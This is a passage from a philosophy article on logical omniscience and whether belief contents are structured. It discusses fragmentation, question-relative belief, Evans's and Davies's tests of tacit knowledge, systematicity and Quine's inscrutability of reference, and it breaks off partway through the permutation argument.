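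Hartry Field objected that people usually know too much about their words to be ignorant in this way. Mia knows what "side", "angle" and "three" mean and how English combines them. Call these facts the rules. In every world where the rules hold, "The figure has three sides" is true just when the figure has three sides, and "The figure has three angles" just when it has three angles. For a simple polygon, these conditions hold in the same worlds, so the rules entail that the two sentences are both true or both false. By the derivation above, anyone who believes the rules also believes this. Yet Mia believes the rules and still hesitates. Speaks makes a similar objection about Fermat's last theorem. Anyone who knows what the sentence stating the theorem means knows facts that entail that the sentence is true.

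Field's objection affects cases where a person understands every word but has failed to see what follows, unlike the fortnight case, where a person who thinks that a fortnight is ten days gets one of the rules wrong. A defender of the metalinguistic reply can say that Mia knows each rule separately but has never put them together. She needs both her knowledge of "side" and her knowledge of "angle" to settle whether the sentences agree. But then a person must be able to believe two things without believing their conjunction, which ought to be impossible if all her beliefs form a single map.

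### Information available for some purposes only

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never believed all three at once in a way that would have let him draw absurd conclusions. Lewis said that his beliefs were fragmented, with different fragments guiding him in different situations. Stalnaker used the same idea to explain deduction as combining fragments, so that what follows from them together comes to hold in one of them.

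Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, introduce the idea with a telephone directory. In the early 1980s, hackers prized directories sorted by number. These contained the same entries as ordinary directories, but a hacker who had only a number could find the name at once. Human memory is similar. Jack, for example, can't remember who lives in apartment 23-H when someone asks him. But if they ask how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately answers that she lives in 23-H.

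Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an access table. Each row lists a situation in which the agent has to act and the information immediately available to her in that situation. In the table below, T is the set of worlds in which Mia's wooden frame has three sides, which is also the set in which it has three angles. Mia has counted the sides but has not thought about the angles.

| Mia's situation | Available at first | Available after she connects corners with sides |
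|---|---|---|
| Someone asks how many sides the frame has | T | T |
| She fetches a strip of felt for each side | T | T |
| Someone asks how many angles the frame has | nothing that settles the number | T |
| She fetches a metal brace for each corner | nothing that settles the number | T |

The table accounts for the handful of braces without giving Mia two contents. Someone who had counted the corners and ignored the sides would have T in the bottom two rows but not the top two. The rule that a polygon has as many angles as sides adds nothing to any row, because it is true in every world. When Mia makes the connection, it changes which rows contain T.

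Elga and Rayo hold that an ordinary belief report is appropriate when a person's table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with the belief, not whenever the information appears in some row of the table. It can therefore be right to report that Mia believes the frame has three sides and wrong to report that she believes it has three angles, although the information is the same.

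A similar treatment works for degrees of belief. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent one state of mind by a family of credence functions, one for each choice condition. Mia can then have a higher credence in T when a bet is about sides than when it is about angles, so her preference for the bet on sides does not require credences in structured contents.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a table can fit almost anything. If its situations are specific enough, it just lists what the agent would do without explaining any of it. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this danger and ask for rows fine enough to cover most of the agent's rational dispositions and broad enough to describe them systematically. Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, doubts that this is enough. If Mary eats beans every day because she thinks they will keep her healthy, the explanation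 works only if her belief can be relied on to guide her from one day to the next. Fragmentation by itself allows a contrary belief to guide her tomorrow.

Hoek's later chapter raises a more damaging objection, about deduction. Each fragment is a set of worlds, so everything that follows from the information in a fragment is already in it, and reasoning can only join fragments. Someone who has the nine axioms of arithmetic in nine separate fragments needs eight steps to join them, whether she wants to show that *a* × *b* = *b* × *a* or to prove Fermat's last theorem. Stalnaker allowed that joining beliefs might be routine in one case and a creative achievement in another, but his theory gives no way to tell which.

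Fragmentation may be the wrong explanation for some of these cases. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, an article in *Manuscrito*, distinguishes fragmentation from an approach that explains limited access by how the mind processes its representations. The telephone directory fits the second approach at least as well. The directory isn't divided into fragments, and searching it by number takes hours only because of the order of the entries.

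### Beliefs as answers to questions

Seth Yalcin, Daniel Hoek and others instead connect belief with questions. They identify a question with a partition, a division of the possible worlds into non-overlapping cells that together include every world. Two worlds are in the same cell when the question has the same complete answer in both, and an answer is a set of cells. "What month is it?" has twelve cells, and "What is the date?" divides each of these further.

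On Hoek's theory, a content is a question paired with an answer. The belief that Paul is going to Paris next week may answer "When is Paul going to Paris?" or "Where is Paul going next week?", and Hoek counts these as two beliefs with the same truth conditions. For Yalcin, contents are sets of worlds, and a person believes them relative to a question. As Hoek notes, Yalcin's theory therefore still treats equivalent contents alike, and it avoids omniscience by denying the fourth step of the derivation. Hoek accepts the fourth step and rejects the third. On his theory, "P" and "P and Q" are the same content only if the question that Q answers is part of the question that P answers. Someone who believes that it is 13 March believes that it is March, because settling the date includes settling the month. In Stalnaker's example, King William III believed that England could avoid war with France,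 but not that it could avoid nuclear war with France, since nobody at the time could have asked about nuclear war.

The belief that Ann is Ben's parent can answer "Who are Ben's parents?", and the belief that Ben is Ann's child can answer "Who are Ann's children?". Three possible worlds are enough to show that these questions partition the worlds differently.

| World | Ben's parents | Ann's children |
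|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ | Ann and Carl | Ben |
| *w*₂ | Ann and Carl | Ben and Dora |
| *w*₃ | Ann and David | Ben |

Ben has the same parents in *w*₁ and *w*₂, so these worlds share a cell of the question about his parents. They are in different cells of the question about Ann's children. The reverse holds for *w*₁ and *w*₃. So Hoek's theory distinguishes the belief that Ann is among Ben's parents from the belief that Ben is among Ann's children, even though the two are true in exactly the same worlds.

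"Is Ann a parent of Ben?" and "Is Ben a child of Ann?" partition the possibilities in the same way, into those where the answer is yes and those where it is no. As an answer to this question, believing that Ann is a parent of Ben is the same as believing that Ben is a child of Ann, despite the different words. The two beliefs differ only as answers to questions about who else is in the family.

The partition for "How many sides does the figure have?" puts the worlds where it has three sides in one group, the worlds where it has four in another, and so on. If the figure is a simple polygon in every world considered, "How many angles does it have?" produces the same groups. The two sentences therefore express the same question, and "three sides" and "three angles" are the same answer to it.

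Stalnaker considered contents tied to questions in 1991 and dismissed them. He could see how they would apply to people who staff information booths, but not how they would explain action in general. *Questions in Action* replies that choices raise questions too. A choice raises a question if any complete answer to the question fixes how good each option would be. A belief that answers a question disposes the agent, in choices that raise that question, to avoid any option that is worse than some alternative in every world where the belief is true. Writing down Ben's parents on a school form raises the question of who his parents are, while buying a present for each of Ann's children raises the question of who her children are. A family friend might fill in the form at once and have no idea how many presents to buy or for whom. Hoek can describe this difference without appealing to words,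 inner sentences or ways of thinking. His account also has an advantage over an access table, because a belief's content determines the situations in which it guides action.

The definition gives the wrong result for Mia's braces. Suppose that bringing *n* braces is worth 1 to her if the frame has *n* corners and 0 otherwise. A complete answer to "How many sides does the frame have?" fixes the value of every option, so the choice raises that question. Mia has an answer to it, so on Hoek's principle she should bring exactly three braces, but she brings a handful. Hoek cannot reply that she has yet to ask whether polygons have as many angles as sides. The answer is yes in every world, so this question has a single cell and there is no distinction for her to miss. It is also the same question as "Is 17 prime?" A defender could say that Mia is uncertain about the word "corner", but that would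 face Field's objection again.

Hoek's account of deduction is more successful when the reasoning depends on a contingent question. An unmarried man is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George, who is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married person? Hoek reports a study by Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich in which 86% of participants said there was not enough information to tell. But the answer is yes, because if Kate is married, the unmarried man is looking at her, and if she isn't, she is looking at George. Telling participants that Kate is either married or not gives them no information, but asking them which it is makes them separate two possibilities they had not distinguished. Hoek models much of deduction this way, as taking on a new question and applying existing beliefs to it.

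Beliefs in Hoek's theory are also less independent than the family example suggests. Hoek requires a rational person's answers to two questions to agree wherever the questions overlap. "Who are Ben's parents?" and "Who are Ann's children?" overlap because a complete answer to either settles whether Ann is Ben's parent. Suppose the family friend names Ann as one of Ben's parents but, when asked about Ann's children, remembers only Dora. Because the friend has a view about Ann's children, Hoek's rule requires that view to include Ben. The theory therefore allows the friend to have no view about Ann's children, but not an incomplete one that leaves Ben out. People do forget in this partial way, and language models show a related failure called the reversal curse.

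In *Idle Questions*, Kipper and colleagues (2024) object that Hoek's theory faces omniscience problems very similar to those it was meant to solve and ties belief too rigidly to action. In *The Problem of Closure and Questioning Attitudes*, Teague argues that the problem returns for attitudes such as wondering. Mia's case shows why one might think so. After counting the sides, she can wonder how many angles there are, but if questions are partitions, she already has the answer to that question.

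### Topics, truthmakers and impossible worlds

Other theories also add something to truth conditions without giving contents sentence-like parts. Yablo holds that a belief has a subject matter, and that someone who believes something thereby believes only those consequences that introduce no new subject matter. A person who believes that the wall is blue need not believe that either the wall is blue or something is wrong with the lights, because she may never have considered the lights. Francesco Berto pairs a set of worlds with a topic, and does not require topics to be partitions. He can therefore say that one of Mia's beliefs is about sides and the other is about angles. But anyone who says this still has to explain what about Mia makes each belief concern one topic and not the other.

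Kit Fine, whose work appears with Yablo's in *Unstructured Content*, defines a content by its truthmakers, the states that make it true and are wholly relevant to its truth. These states are smaller than whole worlds. "It is raining or it isn't" and "Emus can fly or they can't" are true in the same worlds, but states of the weather make the first true and states of emus make the second true. If the frame's having three sides is one state and its having three angles is another, Mia's two beliefs have different contents. The dispute over Sober's machine is about whether there are two states, and truthmakers do not resolve it. In the family case, a single state of Ann's being Ben's parent plausibly makes both beliefs true. Truthmakers may therefore distinguish the two polygon beliefs but not the two family beliefs, which is the opposite of what partitions do.

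Adding impossible worlds separates both pairs. If there is a world in which the frame has three sides and four angles, it fits one of Mia's beliefs and not the other. Hoek points out that philosophers usually describe impossible worlds as collections of sentences, in which case sets of them are structured after all. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has another doubt, because when he overlooks that a chess move allows an easy checkmate, he can't identify any impossible situation to which he gave some credence. He thinks he has the relevant information but fails to access it. The same seems true of Mia, who did not suspect that her frame had four corners when she picked up a handful of braces.

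### What structure still explains

An access table with fine enough rows can record any difference between believing that a figure has three sides and believing that it has three angles, provided the difference affects what Mia says or does. Such differences are therefore compatible with unstructured content, though they refute the simpler theory that a person's information is equally available to her whatever she is doing.

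The better argument for structure is that the differences come in groups. When Mia learns that a polygon has as many angles as sides, she can then fetch the right number of braces for triangles, squares and pentagons, and answer questions about their angles. In a table, this is a change in many rows. On a structured account, a single connection between the concepts of side and angle affects every belief in which either concept occurs. Elga and Rayo could shorten the table by combining the rows into one for tasks that concern angles, but they would then have to say what makes a task concern angles and not sides, and the partition of worlds can't determine that. They themselves say that "modes of presentation are a form of indexing", so a Fregean can reply that her theory explains why the index has those rows.

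However, structure alone does not explain which inferences are easy. As Hoek notes, a theorist who holds that contents resemble sentences still has to specify whether people pass automatically from "A or B" to "B or A". Nor does structure explain why the step from "It is 8:30 pm" to "It is evening" is immediate, since the sentences share no logical form that would account for it. Similarly, a theorist who separates PARENT-OF from CHILD-OF has to add that anyone with both concepts goes from one to the other at once, and that people need to learn some geometry to go from sides to angles.

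The explanation by concepts may also concern the vehicles of Mia's beliefs rather than their contents. Suppose that one brain state is involved in everything she does with corners, and that until her lesson it had no connection to the state that stored her count of the sides. That would explain why her mistakes with braces and with questions about angles began and ended together, and it is compatible with the view that the content of her belief was a set of worlds throughout.

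## Inner causal structure as evidence for structured content

The suggestion that a single brain state causes Mia's mistakes about corners has a parallel in the philosophy of language. Two sets of rules for grammar or meaning can fit everything a speaker says, and philosophers' proposals for choosing between them show in detail how inner causes might favour one of several equivalent descriptions.

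### Rules that fit and rules that guide

W. V. Quine raised the problem in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), where he distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that a rule guides. A falling stone fits the law of gravity. A rule guides someone only if she knows it and can state it, like a Danish schoolchild who has learned English from a grammar book. Native speakers mostly fit the rules in the book without being able to state them.

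Noam Chomsky and his followers thought that rules could guide native speakers implicitly. If so, two systems of rules might allow exactly the same sentences even though only one of them guided the speaker. Quine asked what this could mean, since the strings of words the speaker accepts and rejects would fit both systems equally well. He did not dismiss the idea, but he insisted that it be tied to further observable dispositions, such as a willingness to make certain transformations or inferences and not others.

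Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes an image classifier that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. The network conforms to a rule about pointed and floppy ears, but also to a rule about slit and round pupils. Budding points out that these rules could give different answers on new pictures. A rule about three sides and a rule about three angles, however, give the same answer for every polygon, so evidence for one over the other has to come from something other than the figures they apply to.

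### A language with a hundred sentences

Replying to Quine in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names (*a*, *b*, *c*, ...) and ten predicates (F, G, H, ...). Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. "Fa" means that John is bald, and every other sentence with *a* is also about John.

One theory of this language lists the 100 sentences and gives the meaning of each separately. Another has 21 rules. Ten each specify whom a name stands for, ten each specify what a predicate applies to, and the last specifies that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to the person its name stands for. So if *a* stands for John and F applies to bald things, "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The two theories agree about all 100 sentences.

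Evans proposed that knowing the rules of such a theory consists in having a set of dispositions, one for each expression with a rule of its own. He used what he called a "full-blooded" notion of a disposition, as an underlying state that causes the behaviour. The list then requires 100 separate states. The compositional theory requires twenty, and two of them, one for the name and one for the predicate, explain how a speaker understands any given sentence. If being disposed to understand "Fa" meant only that the speaker would understand it if she heard it, she would have 100 dispositions whichever theory was right.

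This difference has observable consequences. Suppose a learner has heard, with explanations, the 19 sentences that contain *a*, F or both. If she has a state for each word, she now has what she needs to understand the other 81, but if she has a state for each sentence, someone has to teach her those 81 one at a time.

The same holds for loss. A speaker who loses the state for *a* loses ten sentences together. If she had 100 independent states and lost ten at random, the chance that those ten sentences would all share a name or a predicate is 20 divided by the number of ways to choose ten sentences from 100, which is less than one in 800 billion. Even one clean loss of this kind would therefore be very strong evidence against 100 independent states. Evans thought that a full account of the speaker's brain would be decisive. Wright (1986) replies in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical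 Project?* that scientists would rely on patterns of learning and loss to decide which account of the brain to accept.

Martin Davies generalized Evans's idea into the mirror constraint. It requires the causal structure of a speaker's competence to mirror the theory's derivational structure, meaning which rules the theory uses to derive which results. If the theory uses one rule to derive the meanings of ten sentences, a single state of the speaker should help explain how she understands all ten.

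Davies also considered a theory with only twenty rules. It has no separate rule for combining names with predicates, because each predicate's rule says how to combine that predicate with a name. For example, the rule for F says that F followed by any name is true if and only if the person named is bald. Learning and loss do not easily distinguish this theory from the one with 21 rules, so Davies also considered revision. Suppose the speaker discovers that she has misunderstood the language, and that combining a predicate with a name denies that the predicate applies to the person named.

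| | 100 rules | 20 rules | 21 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences she can work out after hearing the 19 | none | 81 | 81 |
| Sentences lost with the state for *a* | there is no such state | 10 | 10 |
| Rules to change after her discovery | 100 | 10 | 1 |

If all her sentences change together, that favours the theory with 21 rules. The title of Davies's 1987 paper asks whether "a 5% difference" can matter, meaning the difference between 20 rules and 21.

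Davies had another reason for caring about revision. Tim Thornton describes the case in a blog essay, *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020). A speaker stores the meanings of the 100 sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, but the cells depend on nutrients that reach them along shared lines. If one line fails, she loses the meanings of ten sentences that share a word, exactly as if she had lost a rule for that word, though she never had one. Davies argues that the supply of nutrients isn't sensitive to the information in the cells, whereas revising a rule is a response to information. Thornton doubts that this is enough, because someone might invent an equally irrelevant mechanism that produced the right pattern of revision.

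### What the tests would show about Mia

The same tests apply to beliefs about polygons. Mia knows how many sides and how many angles a triangle, a square and a pentagon have. These facts form a grid with a row for each figure, a column for sides and a column for angles. If she stored a drawing of each figure, damage to one drawing would remove a row, such as both facts about the square. If she instead lost the angle column, and could still say how many sides each figure had but not how many angles, it would be hard to believe that she had stored only drawings. That pattern would suggest a state that is about angles, whatever the figure.

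The parent/child example is less promising. If Ann's friend stores each family link once, damage to the link between Ann and Ben will remove both the belief that Ann is Ben's parent and the belief that Ben is Ann's child. A friend who can name anyone's parents but can no longer name anyone's children may only have trouble looking up the links in one direction, like someone trying to find the name for a telephone number in an alphabetical directory. She need not have lost a separate concept of a child.

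Evans's conclusions don't transfer easily to belief, because he denied that the states he described were beliefs. His reason, which Wright presents with the example of a rat, is that a belief can serve indefinitely many projects. A rat that has been sick after eating something avoids it from then on. A person who believes that the food is poisonous may also avoid it, but she may instead keep it from her family, give it to an enemy, or eat a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. If a speaker's grasp that *a* stands for John amounts only to the state Evans described, it only helps her understand sentences containing *a*. Evans called such knowledge "tacit" and held that it is cut off from the rest of her reasoning. Thornton concludes that it isn't knowledge.

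However, the method does not depend on this cut-off. Learning, loss and revision are evidence of common causes wherever they occur, and they should be easier to observe for beliefs, because beliefs affect much more of what a person does.

### Wright's doubts

Wright notices that Evans counted 20 states for a theory with 21 rules. The numbers differ because someone with the right dispositions for every name and every predicate already combines them correctly, which leaves nothing for the rule of combination to describe. Davies's test of revision gives this rule something to correspond to, but Evans's own account does not.

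Evans also explains the dispositions in terms of each other. To know that *a* stands for John is to be disposed, for any predicate one knows, to judge correctly when a sentence combining it with *a* is true. To know what a predicate applies to is to have a similar disposition for any name one knows. Wright admits that this matches how we ordinarily think about understanding words. He objects that we should be able to learn from a description of a disposition what it is a disposition to do, but we can learn this from Evans's descriptions only if we already know what the other dispositions are.

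Suppose that learning and loss show that one state is involved in understanding all ten sentences with *a*. Wright's main doubt is whether this gives anyone a reason to adopt the compositional theory of meaning. One could keep the list of 100 sentences and their meanings as a description of what the speaker understands. One could then describe the mechanism with a separate hypothesis, which mentions no meanings, that a single brain state helps to cause her understanding of these ten.

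Thornton reports Alexander Miller's reply that a theory is a theory of meaning, whatever terms it uses, if it has to derive the correct meanings of sentences to be acceptable. This establishes that the 21 rules are semantic rules, but Wright's alternative also assigns the correct meanings to all the sentences. The choice between the two depends on what one expects a theory of meaning to explain.

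Wright himself suggests that a theory of meaning is like a computer program for a homing pigeon. To explain how pigeons find their way, someone might first write a program that takes descriptions of unfamiliar places and gives instructions for flying home, and then investigate how a pigeon's body carries it out. Nobody would suppose that the pigeon knows the program, and Wright sees no reason to expect the pigeon to have a separate state for each item of information in it. Miller's *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) argues that this proposal presupposes the mirror constraint. That seems right if the program is meant to explain how this particular pigeon finds its way, since many different programs would bring a pigeon home.

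### Systematicity and the language of thought

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known argument for structured vehicles of thought in 1988. It seems that anyone who can think that Ann loves Ben can also think that Ben loves Ann, and vice versa. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this the systematicity of thought. It is easy to explain if the two thoughts have vehicles made of the same three parts in different arrangements. If the vehicles were unrelated, it would be a coincidence that the two abilities always go together. Fodor and Pylyshyn took this as evidence for Fodor's language of thought, an inner language whose expressions the mind processes according to how their parts fit together.

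They directed the argument against connectionism, the view that the mind is best understood as a network of simple connected units, like an artificial neural network. *Systematicity redux* states the challenge as a dilemma. If a network can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and if it explains it by containing a language of thought, it isn't an alternative to the language of thought hypothesis.

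Paul Smolensky, Tim van Gelder and David Chalmers replied by describing networks meant to escape the dilemma. Chalmers trained a network to turn active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", into passive ones. The network operated on patterns of activation spread over many units, without first extracting a pattern for each word. Such patterns carry information about the parts of a sentence but don't contain those parts as a written sentence does. Eric Lormand, in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion survives these counterexamples.

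Another reply is that maps are systematic too. A map can show Collingwood east of Fitzroy, and the same parts can be rearranged to show Fitzroy east of Collingwood. Systematicity is therefore good evidence that vehicles have parts that can be rearranged, but weaker evidence that the vehicles are structured like sentences.

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum restated the case in 2023 in a way that bears on this reply. They described a language of thought by six properties that tend to occur together:

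- It has separate constituents, any of which can be kept or lost without the others.
- A constituent stays the same whatever role it fills, so that "Ann" is the same in "Ann loves Ben" and "Ben loves Ann".
- It applies predicates to things.
- It has logical operators such as "not" and "if".
- Its expressions are available for inferences of many kinds.
- Its contents can be abstract, applying to things that look or sound quite different.

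They did not claim that all thought has this format, and allowed for images and maps as well. Their evidence comes from vision, infants, animals, and rapid unconscious reasoning, where one might least expect anything like a sentence. For example, people who briefly see several coloured shapes may remember a shape's colour but forget which way it was pointing. This is the same kind of evidence as Evans's pattern of loss.

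Other evidence concerns inference. Carlo Reverberi and colleagues showed people the sentence "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then flashed a digit too briefly for them to notice. An unnoticed 3 made them quicker to respond to an 8, but an unnoticed 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. We would expect a mere association between the two digits to work in both directions. Experiments also suggest that infants who can't yet talk reason by elimination, concluding that one of two toys must be in a cup once they have seen the other elsewhere. A critic can reply that the infant need only imagine two situations and discard one, which requires no inner symbol for "or". Defenders of unstructured content also describe learning as discarding possible situations. The digit experiment is harder to explain this way because the direction of the conditional affected the processing.

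Artificial networks have complicated the old opposition between connectionism and structure. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, describes a basic deep network as trained to have many input–output dispositions. How it should treat one range of inputs is little guide to how it should treat another, much as in Evans's list of 100 sentences. Shea adds that newer systems with a separate memory store can process items by a common principle that doesn't depend on their particular content. Davies had denied that networks meet his conditions for tacit knowledge, but Budding argues that language models can meet them. The most demanding condition is causal systematicity, which requires all the transitions a rule covers to share a common causal structure. Budding's evidence, which she calls preliminary, comes from experiments that edit a model's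 stored facts.

### Does belief require inner structure?

These arguments concern the causes of a believer's dispositions. A philosopher can accept that people have structured inner states and still deny that belief consists in having them. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, defines belief by a "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions people associate with a given belief. Someone who believes that there is beer in her fridge will typically say so, offer some to a thirsty guest, be surprised to find none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. On this account, she has the belief if she matches the stereotype closely enough, and in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is strictly necessary, and the inner causes of the dispositions are irrelevant.

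The account has an advantage with people who only partly match the stereotype for a belief. Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but does not think Budweiser is a type of beer. Schwitzgebel sees no need to insist that Joe either has or lacks the belief that there is beer in the fridge, because once we know what Joe is disposed to do, feel and infer, we know all there is to know about his belief.

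The same treatment applies to Mia before she connects sides with angles. She closely matches the stereotype for believing that her frame has three sides, but only partly matches the stereotype for believing that it has three angles. By contrast, a person who believes that Ann is Ben's parent will normally match the stereotype for believing that Ben is Ann's child equally well. Schwitzgebel's account can therefore distinguish the two beliefs about the frame without appealing to inner causal structure. But it takes its distinctions from the sentences people use to describe beliefs, and a defender of unstructured content will say that those distinctions are what need explaining.

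Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that the account leaves the dispositions themselves unexplained. They cite a classic experiment with playing cards by Jerome Bruner and colleagues. People asked to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. In a standard pack these are the same cards, so the two groups have equivalent beliefs about which cards to pick. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the structure of their inner representations. Someone who sees a spade recognises it at once as a spade, but if she was asked for cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, she has to take an extra step.

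A dispositionalist could include being slow in the stereotype for the negative belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would ask where the disposition to be slow comes from, and they hold that whatever best explains the generalisations about belief also tells us what belief is. Their main disagreement with Schwitzgebel is over this last claim. Glass and dry biscuits are both fragile, though for different reasons, and a physicist who explained why glass breaks would not have shown that biscuits aren't fragile. If belief is like fragility, structured representations may explain human beliefs without being part of what it is to believe something, and a creature with a very different internal structure could have the same beliefs.

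Their view does make some apparently idle questions testable. Schwitzgebel asks whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that it depends on whether she has stored this or has to work it out, and that, other things being equal, working it out takes longer. A psychologist could therefore time Mia's answers. If after her lesson she was still slightly slower to say how many angles a figure has than how many sides, that would be some evidence that she had stored the number of sides and inferred the number of angles.

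Making inner structure part of belief is risky, because scientists might discover that the brain lacks that structure. Some philosophers concluded that if connectionism is true, there are no beliefs. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) resists this conclusion without denying that everyday talk of beliefs purports to describe the inner causes of behaviour. Schwitzgebel's account avoids this risk because it doesn't make inner structure part of belief.

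### From structured vehicles to structured contents

Suppose that the representationalists are right and that Mia's belief has a vehicle with one part for sides and another for the number three. As with Wright's doubt about Evans, a defender of unstructured content can still assign the structure to the machinery and not to what Mia believes. To rule this out, the argument needs a premise that connects vehicles with contents:

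*If a belief's vehicle has parts that make the same contribution to the truth conditions of every vehicle in which they occur, and if these parts explain how the belief interacts with others in thought, then the content of the belief has constituents that correspond to those parts.*

The restriction to parts that contribute to truth conditions is needed because written sentences also have letters and syllables, and nobody thinks that the proposition that snow is white contains a letter *s*. Even with the restriction, the premise is far from obvious. If a display that shows the numbers from 00 to 99 can no longer form the digit 7, it will fail for the 19 numbers whose numerals include a 7. This pattern of failure is excellent evidence that the display's numerals are built from digits, and each digit makes a regular contribution to which number the numeral stands for. But the number seventeen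 does not itself contain a one and a seven, and in binary it is written 10001. So a structured vehicle that works by regular rules can evidently stand for something that lacks that structure.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation of Frege's puzzle shows that even committed representationalists may not accept the premise in every case. Someone can believe that Mark Twain was a writer without believing that Samuel Clemens was. Following Fodor, they say that she has two representations with the same content and doesn't know that they stand for the same man. The difference between the vehicles explains the case without any difference in content. One could say the same about the two groups of card sorters.

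Similarities between different believers support the premise. Imagine that Mia has a classmate, Tom, whose brain encodes shapes differently. Tom has also counted the sides of a frame without thinking about its corners. He too brings a handful of braces, makes the same mistake with squares, and stops making it after the same lesson. A psychologist would want one explanation for both children. She can't cite the physical form of their vehicles, since the forms differ. She also can't cite the set of worlds in which the frame has three sides, because a third child, who counted the corners and ignored the sides, has a belief with that content too but brings exactly three braces. Mia and Tom each have a belief that involves sides and that they have not connected with angles, and it is natural to describe this as a similarity in what they believe.

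A defender of unstructured content can reply that both children have vehicles with parts arranged in the same way, and that each part has its own unstructured content. The content of the part for sides, for instance, might be a rule that picks out the sides of things in each possible world. She can then explain everything the structured theorist can. But if she lists the contents of the parts in their arrangement, she has written down something very like a Russellian proposition. The two theorists would still disagree about whether to count the arrangement as part of what the children believe or, as Stalnaker does, as the form in which they believe it.

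We use contents both to record what people communicate and to explain how they reason, so the dispute isn't merely about a word. When Mia tells someone that the frame has three sides, she succeeds if he comes to think of it as a triangle, even if his mental drawing shows sides and angles together. The set of worlds is often enough to record what one person learns from another, but explaining why Mia brought too many braces requires the arrangement. The premise is therefore plausible for the contents that explain how people reason, and much less so for the contents they share when they communicate.

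Some philosophers defend structured contents without relying on inner vehicles. In later work, Evans argued that anyone who can think that John is happy, and who has an idea of baldness, must be able to think that John is bald. He took this "Generality Constraint" to show that thoughts are structured, but he meant a structure of abilities. Someone who thinks that John is happy and that Harry is happy uses the same ability twice. If structured content is a structure of abilities, patterns of learning and loss are more direct evidence about it, because they show which abilities people acquire and lose together.

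In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, Davies argues in the opposite direction from the premise. He starts from our ordinary idea of people as thinkers who have concepts and draw inferences, and concludes that the vehicles of their thoughts must be structured. A philosopher who accepts this argument needs further evidence of structured vehicles before citing them as independent support for the concepts it started from. The evidence from cards, digits and patterns of forgetting is useful partly because it does not start from that ordinary idea.

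If Mia's vehicles have separate parts for sides and angles, the premise gives her beliefs about them different contents. It does not do this for the beliefs about Ann and Ben if the believer's vehicle is a family tree. If the believer instead has an inner sentence with a part for the relation, it is still unclear whether that part means PARENT-OF or CHILD-OF. Causal structure shows which parts recur and how they affect one another, but not what they stand for. Some philosophers have argued that one could reassign what every part stands for without changing the truth conditions of any belief.

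## Candidates with the same structure and different reference

Suppose that beliefs have structured contents, and that patterns of learning, loss and inference have shown how many parts a belief has and how they fit together. We still need to determine which object or property each part stands for. Different assignments of objects and properties to the parts can give every belief the same truth conditions, so a belief may have several candidate contents with the same structure.

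### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But a rabbit is present exactly when an undetached part of a rabbit is present, such as an ear still attached to the rabbit. The speaker will therefore assent to "Gavagai?" on the same occasions whether the word applies to rabbits or to their undetached parts. Pointing doesn't settle which it applies to, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one.

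The linguist could point at an ear and then at a foot of the same rabbit and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. It seems the speaker should say yes if the word applies to rabbits and no if it applies to parts. Quine replied that the linguist also has to translate the native words for "is the same as". If they mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker who is talking about parts will say yes too.

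Linguists would choose "rabbit". Quine thought they follow the maxim that a short expression probably refers to something that lasts, is fairly uniform, and moves as a whole against its background. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), an online essay, emphasises that he saw no objective basis for the choice. He held that speech dispositions, known or unknown, settle whatever there is to settle about meaning. If they leave some cases open, "so much the worse for the terminology of meaning". Quine therefore concluded that there is no fact, even an undiscoverable one, about which translation is right.

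The same problem arises for belief. "There is a rabbit" and "There is an undetached rabbit part" have the same form and are true in the same possible worlds. If Mia sees a rabbit, either sentence could give the content of her belief.

### Swapping the objects

The rabbit example works because rabbits and their parts always turn up together. Quine had another argument that doesn't depend on this. He used a "proxy function" to reinterpret a language, replacing each object the language is about with another. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls this Quine's favourite argument for the inscrutability of reference, the thesis that there is no fact about what a word refers to. Davidson gave a version of the argument in 1979, and Hilary Putnam made it famous in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). It is often called the permutation argument, because the function can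 rearrange the objects the language is already about.

Two objects and two worlds are enough to show how it works. The name *a* refers to object 1 and *b* to object 2. The predicate F applies only to object 1 in world *w*₁ and only to object 2 in world *w*₂. We then swap the two objects everywhere, in what the names refer to and in what the predicate applies to.

| | Standard interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
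|---|---|---|
| *a* refers to | 1 | 2 |
| *b* refers to | 2 | 1 |
| F applies in *w*₁ to | 1 | 2 |
| F applies in *w*₂ to | 2 | 1 |
| "F*a*" | true in *w*₁, false in *w*₂ | true in *w*₁, false in *w*₂ |
| "F*b*" | false in *w*₁, true in *w*₂ | false in *w*₁, true in *w*₂ |

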